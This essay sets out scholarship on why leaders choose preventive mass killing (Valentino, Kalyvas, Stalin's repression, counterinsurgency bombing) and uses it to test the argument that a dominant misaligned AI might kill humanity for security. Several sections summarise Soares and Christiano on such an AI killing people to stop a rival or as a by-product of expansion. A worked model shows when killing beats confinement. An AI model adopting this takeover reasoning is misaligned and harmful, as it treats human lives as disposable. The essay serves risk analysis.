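# Preventive mass killing in human conflicts, and what it suggests about a dominant AI

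## Mass killing as a security strategy, and the argument about AI

Mass killing is the intentional killing of very large numbers of noncombatants. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022) estimates that between 80 million and 200 million people have died this way since the start of the twentieth century. The range is wide because records are poor and scholars disagree about which deaths to count. Even the low end is more than twice the 34 million soldiers who died in twentieth-century battles.

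Scholars long attributed mass killing to a society's ethnic hatreds, form of government or collective psychology. Around the turn of this century, some political scientists began to argue that leaders chose many mass killings as a strategy to get rid of a group they feared. Writers on AI have made a similar argument, that an AI with power over humanity might kill people, even without hating them, because they could one day get in its way.

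### Mass killing, genocide and prevention

In *Final Solutions* (2004), the political scientist Benjamin Valentino defined "very large" as at least 50,000 deaths within five years. Any such threshold is a convention. His excludes smaller massacres and killing spread thinly over decades, but it doesn't limit who the victims are, so they may be a people, a social class, or the villagers of one province.

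In law, genocide means deliberately destroying all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, but it leaves out political opponents and economic classes. The political scientist Barbara Harff calls the killing of people for political reasons "politicide". Gregory Stanton, reviewing *Final Solutions* in the *Wilson Quarterly*, finds that three of Valentino's eight main cases meet the legal definition of genocide: the Armenians in the Ottoman Empire, the Holocaust and Rwanda. He classes the other five as politicide: Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, Guatemala, and Afghanistan under Soviet occupation. Stanton complains that this mix favours a political explanation from the start, and he has a point, because a sample with five politicides in eight will tend to make politics look like the main cause.

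"Preventive" also needs defining, because people often confuse it with "pre-emptive" in everyday speech. A pre-emptive attacker believes the other side is about to strike, while a preventive attacker fears a danger that may grow later. The victims of preventive violence need not have done or planned anything, and attackers can almost always find a reason for more of it, since almost any group might become dangerous some day.

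Real cases mix the two. Rwanda's Hutu leaders had driven thousands of Tutsi out of the country decades before 1994, and in 1990 exiles returned as an invading army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front. According to *Mass Killing as a Last Resort* (Su 2010), a student essay on Valentino's book, Valentino thinks the extremists of 1994 were determined not to repeat the mistake of letting people leave who could come back armed. The army was a present enemy, but the Tutsi civilians the extremists killed, including children, were at most a future one.

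### Why leaders choose it

Valentino holds the best-known version of what can be called the strategic account, the view that leaders choose mass killing to defeat a threat or reach a goal when other means seem to fail. He first developed it in his 2001 doctoral thesis at MIT, which describes mass killing as a "goal-oriented policy". He argues that the initiative usually comes from a small group of powerful political or military leaders, and that anyone trying to predict mass killing should study what those leaders want and fear more than the prejudices of the population.

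The fear behind a mass killing can be mistaken. In a passage that Kalyvas (2004) quotes in *The Urban Bias in Research on Civil Wars*, Valentino writes that perpetrators use the strategy to counter "what they see as their most dangerous threats". The Holocaust fits his account because Hitler and his circle believed that German Jews were a threat. German Jews threatened nobody, but that belief drove the policy.

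Valentino also holds that killing tends to come late, after leaders have tried less drastic measures. Before forced collectivization (the seizure of peasant land for state-run farming), the Soviet leadership had tried and failed to control agriculture during the civil war, then retreated to allowing limited markets. In Germany, he argues, no document from before 1941 proves a plan for systematic extermination, but there is ample evidence of plans to deport Jews or make them emigrate. Stanton disputes this, saying that the Ottoman authorities used deportation into the Syrian desert as a method of killing and never as an alternative to it, and that the extremists in Rwanda let no Tutsi escape. He adds that Valentino does not properly explain why the leaders wanted these groups gone.

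His last objection seems the strongest. A progression from emigration to deportation to murder can show that leaders turned to killing when other methods of removal failed, but not that removal was a sensible response to anything. The strategic account explains how leaders chose their methods much better than how they chose their enemies.

The claim about public support bears most directly on AI. Valentino thinks that a few people can carry out a mass killing. *An Explanatory Account of Stalin's "Great Terror" and the Rwandan Genocide*, a student dissertation published by E-International Relations, lists his conditions: a small, well-armed and organised body of willing perpetrators, a passive public, and victims who lack organisation and any realistic means of defence or escape. Leader Maynard says that mass killing generally needs the support or acquiescence of substantial parts of society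 over months or years. The two views are closer than they sound, because acquiescence is more or less what Valentino means by passivity, but they differ on whether leaders must work to obtain it. If Valentino is right, popular reluctance protects victims only weakly, and an agent that could do without human helpers would not face even that check.

*Final Solutions* concentrates on three types of mass killing. Communist mass killings, in the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia, resulted from attempts to remake a whole society quickly, especially its farming. Ethnic mass killings, in the Ottoman Empire, Nazi Germany and Rwanda, resulted from attempts to remove a group the leaders considered dangerous. Valentino classifies both as "dispossessive" killing, in which the regime takes away people's land, property or way of life and meets, or expects, resistance. He classifies counter-guerrilla mass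 killings, in Guatemala and Afghanistan, as "coercive" killing, which aims to win a war. He admits that some cases, including Indonesia and Uganda, do not fit the scheme.

The security motive is easiest to see in guerrilla wars. Guerrillas depend on villagers for food, shelter and information. The guerrillas are hard to find, but Valentino describes the villagers as "virtually defenseless and impossible to conceal" (quoted in Chenoweth's *Political Violence Thought of the Week*). Some governments have therefore found it easier to attack the villagers than the fighters. Valentino argues that this happens mostly where the guerrillas are so strong and popular that the government feels seriously threatened. He later tested this claim statistically with Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay.

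Kalyvas calls Valentino's book an important step but warns about its evidence on guerrilla wars. Valentino relied on published secondary accounts, most of them written by city-based intellectuals about wars that peasants fought in the countryside. In his own fieldwork in Greece, Kalyvas found massacres that no history had recorded. So the guerrilla cases may be a fair guide to what governments feared but a much poorer guide to what happened in the villages and why.

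### Three motives for an AI to kill

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers or humanity want. That conflict alone gives it no reason to kill anyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, offers two reasons why an AI wholly indifferent to people would still kill them. The first is that living things contain energy and matter that the AI could put to other uses. The second is security, because humans who have just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could build another. Humans alone might stand no chance against the first AI, but the new one could be a real rival. Soares therefore argues that the AI would do better to "nip that problem in the bud" by killing people before they build it.

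An AI that wanted to guard against a rival could build all its infrastructure to withstand whatever people produced next, or watch people closely enough to stop them. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than either, because the people being watched would be clever and would try to subvert the monitoring.

Commenters under the post addressed this comparison. One argued that an AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person, using resources that are not large compared with the food and energy the person consumes. Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI risk, conceded that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. For a very powerful AI, he considered the security gain negligible. He guessed that even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans with much less than a trillionth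 of its resources.

Soares can accept that figure and keep his conclusion, because if an AI gives no weight to human lives, even a gain of a trillionth is enough to decide its choice. Christiano answers that with stakes so small, even a very slight preference about people, for or against, would outweigh the gain, and he finds it hard to be confident that an AI would have none. Soares replies that getting an AI to care even a little, in the right way, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. Here they disagree about the likely psychology of advanced AI, which no historical case can settle.

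Killing for security differs from killing as a by-product. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as it could might ruin the climate or block out the sun, and people would die without anyone intending it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides events that kill all or almost all humans first by whether anyone intended the killing, and then by whether the intent was a state's, an institution's, an individual's or an AI's. Christiano thinks damage from rapid industrialization is a more plausible cause of death than an AI wanting the energy in living things. He also guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. That delay is trivial over the long run, but it could matter a lot to an AI racing another AI, and he considers such a conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die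 after a takeover.

The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, the forced industrial and farming drive of 1958 to 1962, is a rough human counterpart to by-product killing by an AI, and a closer one than the Rwandan genocide. Valentino includes the famine in his book although, by Su's summary, he does not believe that Mao set out to starve anyone. He believes that Mao was prepared to accept the violence in order to carry out his programme.

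An AI might also want people dead, or want something that their survival directly prevents. Christiano lists this possibility separately, saying that AI systems may have preferences about the Earth in particular, or "may just not like humans very much". Critch and Tsimerman's scheme groups such an AI with one that kills for security, since both intend to kill.

But the difference in motive matters to anyone hoping to avert the killing. An AI that kills for security no longer has a reason to kill once people are harmless, or once it can easily keep them so. Being harmless doesn't protect people from an AI that hates them. It also doesn't protect them if their deaths would be a by-product of the AI's other activities, in which case their survival depends on whether the AI will accept some delay. Only the security motive leaves room for the alternatives that human victors have sometimes chosen,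 such as disarming a defeated enemy or governing it.

### From leaders to an AI

The case for expecting an AI to act as Valentino's leaders did has five steps.

1. Leaders have chosen mass killing when they saw a group as a grave threat, when other ways of dealing with it had failed or looked worse, and when little restrained them.
2. Their reasons were largely reasons of security and power, which an agent without human emotions could also have.
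3. An AI that humans can no longer defeat (a dominant AI) could be in the same position. People might still sabotage it or build a rival, guarding them would cost it something, and nobody could punish it.
4. An AI that picks actions by their effect on its goals would compare killing with the alternatives much as those leaders did.
5. Therefore such an AI may kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, as a precaution.

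Step 1 describes a tendency, and it is weaker than a list of atrocities suggests. Leader Maynard points out that most periods of war and upheaval pass without mass killing, and he cites an estimate that states have targeted civilians in between a fifth and a third of all wars. Valentino's book includes short accounts of guerrilla wars in which governments did not kill on a large scale, but its eight main cases are all mass killings. Those eight cases can show how leaders reasoned when they killed, but not how often the same reasoning led to something milder.

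The argument depends mostly on step 2. Leader Maynard accepts that perpetrators think in terms of security, but he denies that circumstances alone lead them to conclude that civilians must die. He thinks leaders reach that conclusion through an extreme political worldview that presents those civilians as dangerous and guilty, and that leaders without such a worldview nearly always choose something less drastic in the same situation. If he is right, an AI would resort to mass killing only if it had a similar worldview or was so indifferent to people that it didn't need one.

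Step 3 has its own difficulty because its conditions tend not to occur together. While people can still defeat a misaligned AI, they are a large threat to it, but the restraints on it are also large because it has to fear retaliation and may need human workers. Once people can no longer defeat it, the restraints disappear, and so does most of the threat. The prospect that people might build a rival AI is therefore important to the argument, because it is the one human threat that could stay serious after humans had lost every other means of resistance.

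Even if all five steps hold, they show only that an AI *may* kill. The record contains at most a few dozen episodes, all carried out by humans who lived among other armed states, so it can't be used to calculate the probability that an AI would do the same. It does show that people in power have killed enormous numbers of others to be safe from them, often when milder options were available. It also suggests which facts about an AI would matter, such as how dangerous it thought people were, what it would lose by choosing an alternative, and whether anyone could punish it for killing. The killings are evidence for step 5, but the cases in which rulers feared a group and then disarmed it, expelled it or left it alone are evidence against it.

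## Killing suspects or killing whole groups: the role of information

A ruler who fears a group usually believes that only some of its members are dangerous, but he cannot tell which. He may try to find those people and kill only them, which is selective violence, or he may use indiscriminate violence, which targets people for where they live or what group they belong to, whatever they have done. The choice depends heavily on what he can find out. Kalyvas has explained how this works in civil wars, and three economists have applied a similar idea to Stalin.

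### Informers and territorial control

Guerrilla wars have no front line, and the fighters look like everyone else. Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of his book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, calls this the "identification problem". He cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made any contact with the insurgents. An army also can't rely on asking villagers whom they support, because frightened people tend to support whoever is watching. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, the Vietcong reported that 90 percent of the villagers backed the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted in a recent election, nearly all of them for anti-Communists.

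Kalyvas therefore builds his model on what people do, whatever they may feel. Each armed group wants civilians to help it and, above all, not to help its enemy. It can threaten to kill anyone who helps the enemy, but the threat works only if it can find out who those people are. Their neighbours often know, but will inform only if they expect to survive doing so, which depends on whether the group controls the village well enough to protect them from revenge. A group with enough control can therefore get the information it needs to use violence selectively.

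Kalyvas divides a country at war into five zones, from full government control, through an evenly contested middle, to full insurgent control. Where a group has full control, helping its enemy is so risky that few people try, so the group has few people to punish. Where a group has most of the control, some people still help the enemy and others will inform on them, so Kalyvas expects selective killing to be most common there. In evenly contested villages, hardly anyone dares to inform, so he expects little selective killing even though the two sides are competing hardest there. A group with almost no control has no informers, so any violence it uses is likely to be indiscriminate.

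Punishing individuals gives everyone else a reason to obey, since obedience keeps them safe. Killing a whole village removes that reason, because the obedient die along with the guerrillas' helpers, and people in the next village may decide that they would be safer on the other side. Kalyvas concludes that indiscriminate violence tends to be counterproductive, but he adds in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (2012) that this depends on the other side being able to offer protection. People with nowhere else to go cannot defect. He argues in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* that armed groups often kill indiscriminately even where it harms their own cause, because it takes far fewer resources than finding out who did what.

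In *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025) reduce the argument to a short game. Someone has tried to help an armed group's enemy, and the group has a suspect. The suspect is guilty with probability α, which rises with the group's control of the territory. If the group lets him go, it loses s, because the culprit stays free to help the enemy. If it kills him and he is guilty, it loses nothing. If it kills him and he is innocent, it loses s plus a penalty c for the anger that the killing causes. The group therefore does better by killing him when α is greater than c/(s + c). A civilian who would gain r by helping the enemy, and who values his own life at 1, will take the risk only if α is at most r/(1 + r), so killing happens when α is between these two limits.

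If c is as large as s, the group needs a more than 50 percent chance of having the right person. If c is a tenth of s, a chance of just over 9 percent is enough. So an armed group may kill indiscriminately because it knows little, or because it hardly minds killing the wrong people.

### Greek villages and later tests

Kalyvas tested his predictions on the violence of the Greek Civil War in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece. He used interviews, court archives and secondary sources to reconstruct what had happened in every village. Guy Lancaster, reviewing the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, credits him with overturning the assumption that the most contested areas suffer the most violence.

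One Greek region is a narrow test of the model, but Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher later tested it in South Vietnam, using the US military's ratings of who controlled each hamlet. The Vietcong did far more selective killing in hamlets they mostly controlled than in hamlets that were contested, fully under their control, or held by the government. American and South Vietnamese forces bombed and shelled most heavily the hamlets under total Vietcong control, where they were least able to tell one villager from another. Both results fit the model.

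Other researchers found that a strong attacker can get information without controlling the territory. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, Gonzalo Vargas found that paramilitaries killed selectively even in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled, because guerrilla defectors told them whom to look for. They also killed for reasons unrelated to informers, to protect their trade in stolen petrol and to enforce rules of conduct. Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi found that Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled, which they attribute to Israel's far greater power. Rex Douglass argues that in Vietnam the threat of random attack could frighten civilians into giving information.

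Information also mattered less where the war had front lines. Laia Balcells found that in the Spanish Civil War, the first round of killing behind the lines was worst in towns where pre-war elections had been close. Later rounds were worst in the towns where the first had been worst, which suggests revenge.

Kikuta and his co-authors make a more basic criticism. Kalyvas treats control as a given, but armed groups partly choose how much they have, sometimes by tacit agreement. In the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, government militia ruled by day and the Vietcong collected taxes by night. A group that expects killing to work well may settle for partial control of a village, while one that expects more from a battle will fight for all of it. Partly controlled villages would then be the ones where groups already expected killing to work, and simple statistical comparisons, including those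 in Kalyvas's book, would exaggerate the effect of control. These criticisms cast less doubt on the link between information and selective killing than on the link between territory and information, which seems to weaken as the attacker gets stronger.

### Violence that selects by group

Kalyvas's argument assumes that the attacker wants obedience and that civilians can choose to give it. Berman and Matanock (2015) write in *The Empiricists' Insurgency*, a review of research on guerrilla conflicts, that combatants may turn to forced resettlement, ethnic cleansing or even genocide if civilians are irrevocably committed to one side.

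Much of this killing is what the political scientist Scott Straus calls "group-selective" violence. Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues explain in *Civilian Victimization and Ethnic Civil War* (2019) that such violence targets a particular group but does not discriminate among its members. One of their examples is the Guatemalan government's campaign against the Maya. The rebels had only marginal support at first, and the campaign increased it. Using data from around the world, they find that a state that kills members of an ethnic group raises the risk of civil war with that group, most of all if the group had not rebelled before.

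When a government is looking for informers, accurate information about what people have done helps innocent villagers. Information does little for the victims of a government that regards group membership itself as the threat. Such a government needs to know only who belongs to the group, and an accurate register makes its victims easier to find.

### The innocent in Stalin's terror

Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, try to explain why a ruler might knowingly kill people who were no danger to him. In their model, a ruler loses power if the share of enemies in the population rises above some limit. His secret police label people as enemies or not, and they are right more often than wrong. If the share of enemies exceeds the limit, he executes, imprisons or exiles people labelled as enemies until the share among those who remain is low enough.

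Suppose that 10 percent of the population are enemies of the ruler, and he can survive if no more than 8 percent are. If the police label nine people in ten correctly, half of those they label as enemies are innocent, and he must remove nearly 5 percent of the population. If they label only seven in ten correctly, four-fifths of the supposed enemies are innocent, and he must remove about 16 percent, which is more people than he has enemies. Once a ruler has chosen repression, better information therefore reduces the number of victims. But Gregory and his co-authors also show that it makes repression more attractive relative to holding elections.

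They compare the model with three Soviet campaigns, leaving aside Stalin's purge of his rivals. In 1930 the regime attacked the kulaks, the better-off peasants. It set a limit of 60,000 executions and camp sentences for the opening months, and the security police carried out about 65,000. Moscow refused regional requests to raise the limit and complained when officials mistook middling peasants for kulaks. The "mass operations" of 1937 and 1938 began with limits of about 76,000 executions and 193,000 prison sentences, and ended with roughly 387,000 executions and 381,000 prison sentences.

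In 1937 the Soviet leadership expected that some of the people it targeted would be innocent. Stalin told citizens that reporting suspects was useful even if only 5 percent of their reports were right. Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the security police, told his officials it was "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away".

Gregory and his co-authors explain the difference partly by the quality of information. Local officials could recognise a kulak by his land and livestock. In 1937 the targets included vague categories such as "socially dangerous elements". The police had some 500,000 informants, but much of what they learned came from self-interested denunciations and from torture. Prisoners under interrogation named friends and acquaintances, who became the next suspects. Officials who let a supposed enemy go risked their own arrest. The published version, *Rational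 dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), concludes that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not real enemies.

The third campaign, against Poles, Germans and other national minorities, fits less well. The police executed about 247,000 people and imprisoned about 97,000, without central quotas. Gregory and his co-authors rate the police's information as extremely good, since internal passports recorded nationality. But knowing who was Polish did not help the police identify spies. This was group-selective violence, and only someone who already believed that Poles were enemies would call it accurate. One officer told a Pole that the police had nothing against him but that he had to sign the record because of his nationality.

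The model is also hard to prove wrong. Stalin was more secure in 1937 than in 1930, which by itself should have meant fewer victims. Gregory and his co-authors explain the higher number by arguing that he saw more enemies and had worse information about them. Nobody can measure either factor directly, and three campaigns in one country are too few to show how much each mattered. Gregory and his co-authors claim only that the campaigns are consistent with the model. They also take Stalin's idea of a threat as given, though they admit that it is hard to imagine many of his victims as even a future danger.

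Stalin's regime also differed from Kalyvas's armed groups in its secrecy. It told relatives that people it had executed were serving prison sentences. A group that kills informers to frighten others needs people to know why the victims died, but a ruler who only wants certain people gone does not. He therefore has less reason to care whether obedient people feel safe.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, one person in 100 is an enemy, and each enemy left alone does the ruler 100 units of harm. He cannot tell who the enemies are, so the expected harm from each person is 1 unit. If a living person is worth 2 units to him, in labour, taxes or anything else, he gains more by sparing the whole group than by killing it.

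Now suppose the ruler has a test that flags 90 percent of enemies and 5 percent of innocent people. In a group of 10,000, it flags 90 of the 100 enemies and 495 of the 9,900 innocents. About 15 percent of the 585 flagged people are enemies, so the expected harm from each of them is about 15. Only 10 of the 9,415 people it does not flag are enemies, so the expected harm from each is about 0.1. A ruler who values each person at 2 will now kill the flagged people and spare the rest.

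The test makes things worse under this ruler, who would have killed nobody without it and now kills 495 innocent people. A ruler who values a person at 0.5 would have killed everyone without the test, and with it he kills only the people it flags.

Now suppose that a person's value to the ruler falls to 0.05. The test is as accurate as before, but even an unflagged person's expected harm, 0.10, is now twice his value, so the ruler kills everyone. A sharper test could bring the expected harm below 0.05, and the ruler would then spare the unflagged. With the original test, he would also spare them if each killing lost him 0.06 through retaliation or damage to his reputation. But if people were worth nothing to him and he lost nothing by killing them, no test that still missed an occasional enemy could protect them. Better information protects people only while they are worth something to the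 ruler or he would lose something by harming them. The same would hold for an AI that could watch people far more closely than any secret police.

The result changes if the ruler has an option that loses him less. Suppose he loses 0.03 for each person he confines, confinement removes nine-tenths of the danger, and a confined person is worth as much to him as a free one.

| Value of a living person to the ruler | No test | Test | Test, with confinement available |
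|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Spares everyone | Kills the 585 flagged | Confines everyone |
| 0.5 | Kills everyone | Kills the 585 flagged | Kills the 585 flagged, confines the rest |
| 0.05 | Kills everyone | Kills everyone | Kills the 585 flagged, confines the rest |

At a value of 0.05, confinement saves the 9,415 unflagged people. At a value of 2, it saves the flagged people as well, but the unflagged lose their freedom, because confining each of them takes 0.03 and removes almost 0.1 of expected harm.

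These results depend on confinement being cheap and lasting, but deportation, the nearest Soviet equivalent, was expensive and often didn't last. By May 1930 the regime had deported about 100,000 kulak families, short of its target of 154,000, because moving and resettling them cost so much. Over the next few years many of the deported peasants returned home, legally or otherwise, angrier than when they left. Stalin's directive of July 1937, which began the mass operations, included returning kulaks among the people to arrest and shoot.

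## Whether killing civilians defeats insurgencies

A ruler who kills people to be safe from them may end up with more enemies. Guerrilla wars are a good source of evidence on this because governments have fought many of them and, in a few, someone recorded what the government did in each village and what the rebels did next.

### When governments turn to mass killing

Mao Zedong compared guerrillas to fish and the population to the water they swim in, and governments have sometimes tried to defeat guerrillas by killing the civilians around them. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000, using Valentino's usual threshold for a mass killing. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely where local people gave the guerrillas strong active support, or where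 the guerrillas posed a major military threat to the regime. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) replicated the finding that guerrilla wars are worse than conventional ones.

These results support the strategic account, since a calculating government would gain most from killing civilians when civilians were sustaining a dangerous enemy. They don't establish the motive, because a government losing to a popular rebellion also has more reason to be frightened and vengeful.

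The comparison is open to question. The 147 wars include wars between states, civil wars and colonial wars. *Civilized Barbarism*, an article on colonial violence, objects that pooling them hides the distinct reasons why colonial armies harmed civilians. Krcmaric (2018), in *Varieties of civil war and mass killing*, compared civil wars only with other civil wars, and gave two reasons to doubt that guerrilla wars are the most dangerous for civilians. A government fighting guerrillas needs the population's cooperation, which gives it a reason to protect civilians. And conventional civil wars, in which armies fight each other openly, can be very deadly for anyone in their path. Using newer data on the type of war and mass killing, he found that mass killings were more likely to begin during conventional civil wars than during guerrilla ones.

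Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, also sorted civil wars by how the two sides fought, and found that civilians suffered most in guerrilla wars. The disagreement may come partly from what each study measured. Krcmaric asked when a mass killing starts, while Balcells and Kalyvas asked how badly civilians fared, and a long guerrilla war can do enormous harm through many smaller massacres. Still, the link between guerrilla war and mass killing is less certain than it looked in 2004.

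That would not refute the strategic account, because governments can have strategic reasons to kill in any kind of war. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, a study by the political scientist Alexander Downes, attributes attacks on civilians to governments' desperation to win and to save their own soldiers in long wars of attrition, and to their wish to conquer and annex territory. Uzonyi's *State-Committed Mass Atrocities in Civil Wars* (2026) treats uncertainty as a key factor in the escalation to atrocity.

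### Shelled villages and bombed hamlets

Most scholars of counterinsurgency agree with Kalyvas that indiscriminate killing tends to backfire, and many add that survivors want revenge. His review cites at least a hundred studies and 45 historical cases, though he admits that his conclusion does not rest on systematic research.

Lyall (2009) argues in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* that much of this evidence is unreliable. Researchers can ask people who joined the rebels after an atrocity why they did so, but they have no record of the people it frightened into staying at home. Counts of rebel groups can also mislead. After German troops destroyed the Russian village of Liakhovo in the Second World War, the number of partisan bands in the area rose from 39 to 74, but the historian Alexander Hill found that existing bands had split up because German violence had made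 it too dangerous to gather in large groups. Hill concluded that this violence suppressed the partisans until the autumn of 1943, when Germany was visibly losing the war.

Lyall suggests two ways indiscriminate violence might weaken rebels. On a large scale, it can empty the countryside, depriving them of food, taxes and shelter. On a smaller scale, it can lead villagers to blame the rebels for attracting the government's fire and press them to stop.

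Lyall tested the idea in Chechnya, where Russian artillery struck some villages and left others alone between June 2000 and December 2005. He attributes about 71 percent of the strikes to a practice of firing at random times, and most of the rest to drunkenness and accidents. If he is right, the shelled villages had mostly done nothing to attract the shelling. He paired each of 159 strikes with a similar village that the artillery had not hit, matching them on factors such as population, poverty, altitude, the presence of a Russian garrison, and recent rebel attacks. He then compared the average number of rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after the strike. He did the same for villages within five kilometres, in case the rebels had moved there.

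| Average rebel attacks per village | 90 days before | 90 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Matched villages, not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 |
| Neighbours of shelled villages | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| Neighbours of matched villages | 1.72 | 1.62 |

The number of attacks per village fell by about 0.5 more in the shelled villages than in the others, a reduction of 24 percent. Attacks in the villages neighbouring each group hardly differed, so there is no sign that the violence moved elsewhere. Lyall calculates that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks, with a plausible range of 28 to 136, and saved the lives of about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen. The shelling killed at least 265 people.

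That is fewer than two deaths per strike, so Lyall's result concerns harassment and provides little evidence about mass killing. He also warns against using a 90-day result to predict who will win a war.

Evidence from Vietnam suggests the opposite. Kocher and his co-authors combined the US military's five-point hamlet ratings with pilots' reports of where they had dropped their bombs, covering more than 10,000 hamlets in the second half of 1969. Of the hamlets that the Vietcong fully controlled in July, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still fully controlled by it in December, compared with 51 percent of the unbombed ones. Of the hamlets that the Vietcong mostly controlled, 39 percent of the bombed ones had become contested or gone over to the government by December, compared with half of the unbombed ones.

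The Americans bombed hamlets under full Vietcong control about ten times as often as hamlets under full government control, so the bombed hamlets might just be ones the government was going to lose anyway. To address this, Kocher and colleagues account for Vietcong strength in the surrounding district and match bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that were alike in other respects. In the matched comparison, bombing still made a hamlet under full Vietcong control about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way.

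They also use a statistical method that isolates the part of September's bombing predicted by the hamlets' July and August ratings. The method assumes that, among hamlets with the same September rating, the earlier ratings are related to the December ratings only because they led to bombing. This is doubtful, because the ratings were rough and the earlier ones probably hold extra information about Vietcong strength. The estimates also look too large to be true, since they imply that one more bombing mission moves a hamlet about 1.4 points towards the Vietcong on a five-point scale.

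Dell and Querubin found a better way round the problem by comparing places that were almost identical but received different amounts of bombing. The American military used an algorithm to help choose targets, and the algorithm rounded its scores, so one place's score could round up while a similar place's score rounded down. Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government, and reduced participation in non-communist civic life. This is the strongest evidence that the bombing backfired, because little except the rounding separated the places.

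### Why Chechnya and Vietnam differ

Differences of scale can't explain the contrast, because the Chechen study and Kocher's both compared small settlements and measured the effect after about three months. Kocher and his co-authors point out that Lyall counted attacks while they measured control, and that rebels who fully control a village have little need to attack anyone there. A fall in attacks could then be a sign of rebel success. But Dell and Querubin found that bombing also raised the Vietcong's military activity, so the choice of measure explains at most part of the contrast.

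The kind of rebel group seems to matter more. By 2000 the Chechen rebels had split into 70 or 80 groups of 10 to 25 fighters, organised mainly by village, and an angry village had some chance of making its own group stop. The Vietcong had a party hierarchy and could call on North Vietnam for support, so a single hamlet had little influence over them and could not stop the bombing by refusing to help them.

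Brandsch (2020), in *Killing Civilians in Civil War*, argues that indiscriminate violence can both enrage and intimidate people, and that the people it is meant to frighten may live outside the place attacked. In November 1941, after partisans killed two officers and a soldier in the Ukrainian village of Baranivka, a German company went there and shot ten villagers chosen at random. The army may have accepted that Baranivka would hate it if the surrounding villages took the warning. Studies that compare attacked places with spared ones can miss such an effect, because fear may have changed the spared places too. Lyall's figures for neighbouring villages show no sign of it, but people may not learn from a few random shells how to avoid the next ones.

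### From villages to whole wars

Brandsch also finds it implausible that governments would use this kind of violence in so many conflicts if it were always a mistake. That may be right, but governments can persist in a mistake for years. In 1969, air forces took up as much as 47 percent of the combined American and South Vietnamese military budgets, while American officers were already collecting the data later used to show that bombing hamlets was counterproductive.

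It is also hard to judge whether mass killing works by looking at which side won, because governments do not choose it at random. Suppose that governments facing weak rebels win 80 percent of their wars and almost never resort to mass killing, while governments facing strong rebels win 20 percent of the time without it and 30 percent with it. A comparison of all these wars could show governments that used mass killing winning 30 percent of the time and the rest winning far more often. That might suggest that mass killing loses wars, although in this example it helps. Valentino and colleagues found that regimes are more likely to resort to mass killing when rebels seriously threaten them, so comparisons of real wars risk the same error.

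The bias can also make killing look more effective than it is. Balcells and Kalyvas found that civilians suffer most in guerrilla wars and, with less confidence, that governments tend to win them. Rebels usually resort to guerrilla warfare because the government is much stronger than they are. That strength helps explain both the government's victories and its freedom to attack civilians, so the pattern doesn't show that the killing produced the victories.

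Detailed histories of single wars avoid some of these problems. *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (Downes, 2007) studies the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, in which Britain defeated Boer guerrillas in southern Africa by using indiscriminate violence against noncombatants. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Counterguerrilla Mass Killing* (Pischedda, 2010), Downes thinks that the violence cut the guerrillas off from the people and supplies they relied on, and that the suffering of civilians persuaded fighters to give up. Downes concludes that such a campaign is likely to succeed when the population supporting the rebels is small, the area is small, and the rebels have neither a refuge nor supplies from abroad.

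Pischedda examined Sudan's second civil war, between the government in Khartoum and rebels in the south. From 1983 to 2005 the war caused two million deaths and drove more than four million people from their homes. It ended in a settlement that gave the south a substantial share of political power and economic resources. The rebels advanced quickly when neighbouring states gave them military support, and the government had the advantage when that support dwindled. He explains this by arguing that mass killing works mainly by destroying the resources rebels need, and fails when foreigners replace those resources.

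His explanation fits the pattern, but so does the simpler one that the killing did nothing for the government and the rebels gained ground whenever foreigners armed them. Sudan is better evidence that outside support can defeat a policy of mass killing than that the policy works when rebels lack such support.

### Killing before, during and after a war

The timing of a mass killing seems to affect how long peace lasts. The political scientists Uzonyi and Hanania, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal*, analysed all civil wars between 1946 and 2006. They found that peace lasted longer when a government had carried out a mass killing during the war, and that fighting resumed sooner when the killing began after the war. They argue that wartime killing reduces the opposition's opportunities to return to fighting, while post-war killing gives people new reasons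 to fight and leaves them able to do so.

Uzonyi and Hanania say that their result holds even when they account for the circumstances in which governments are more likely to kill. But the result is about how long peace lasts, which is a narrow measure of success. By this measure, a country is at peace even if the government's opponents are too broken to fight, and a government that reached a compromise through killing counts the same as one that won.

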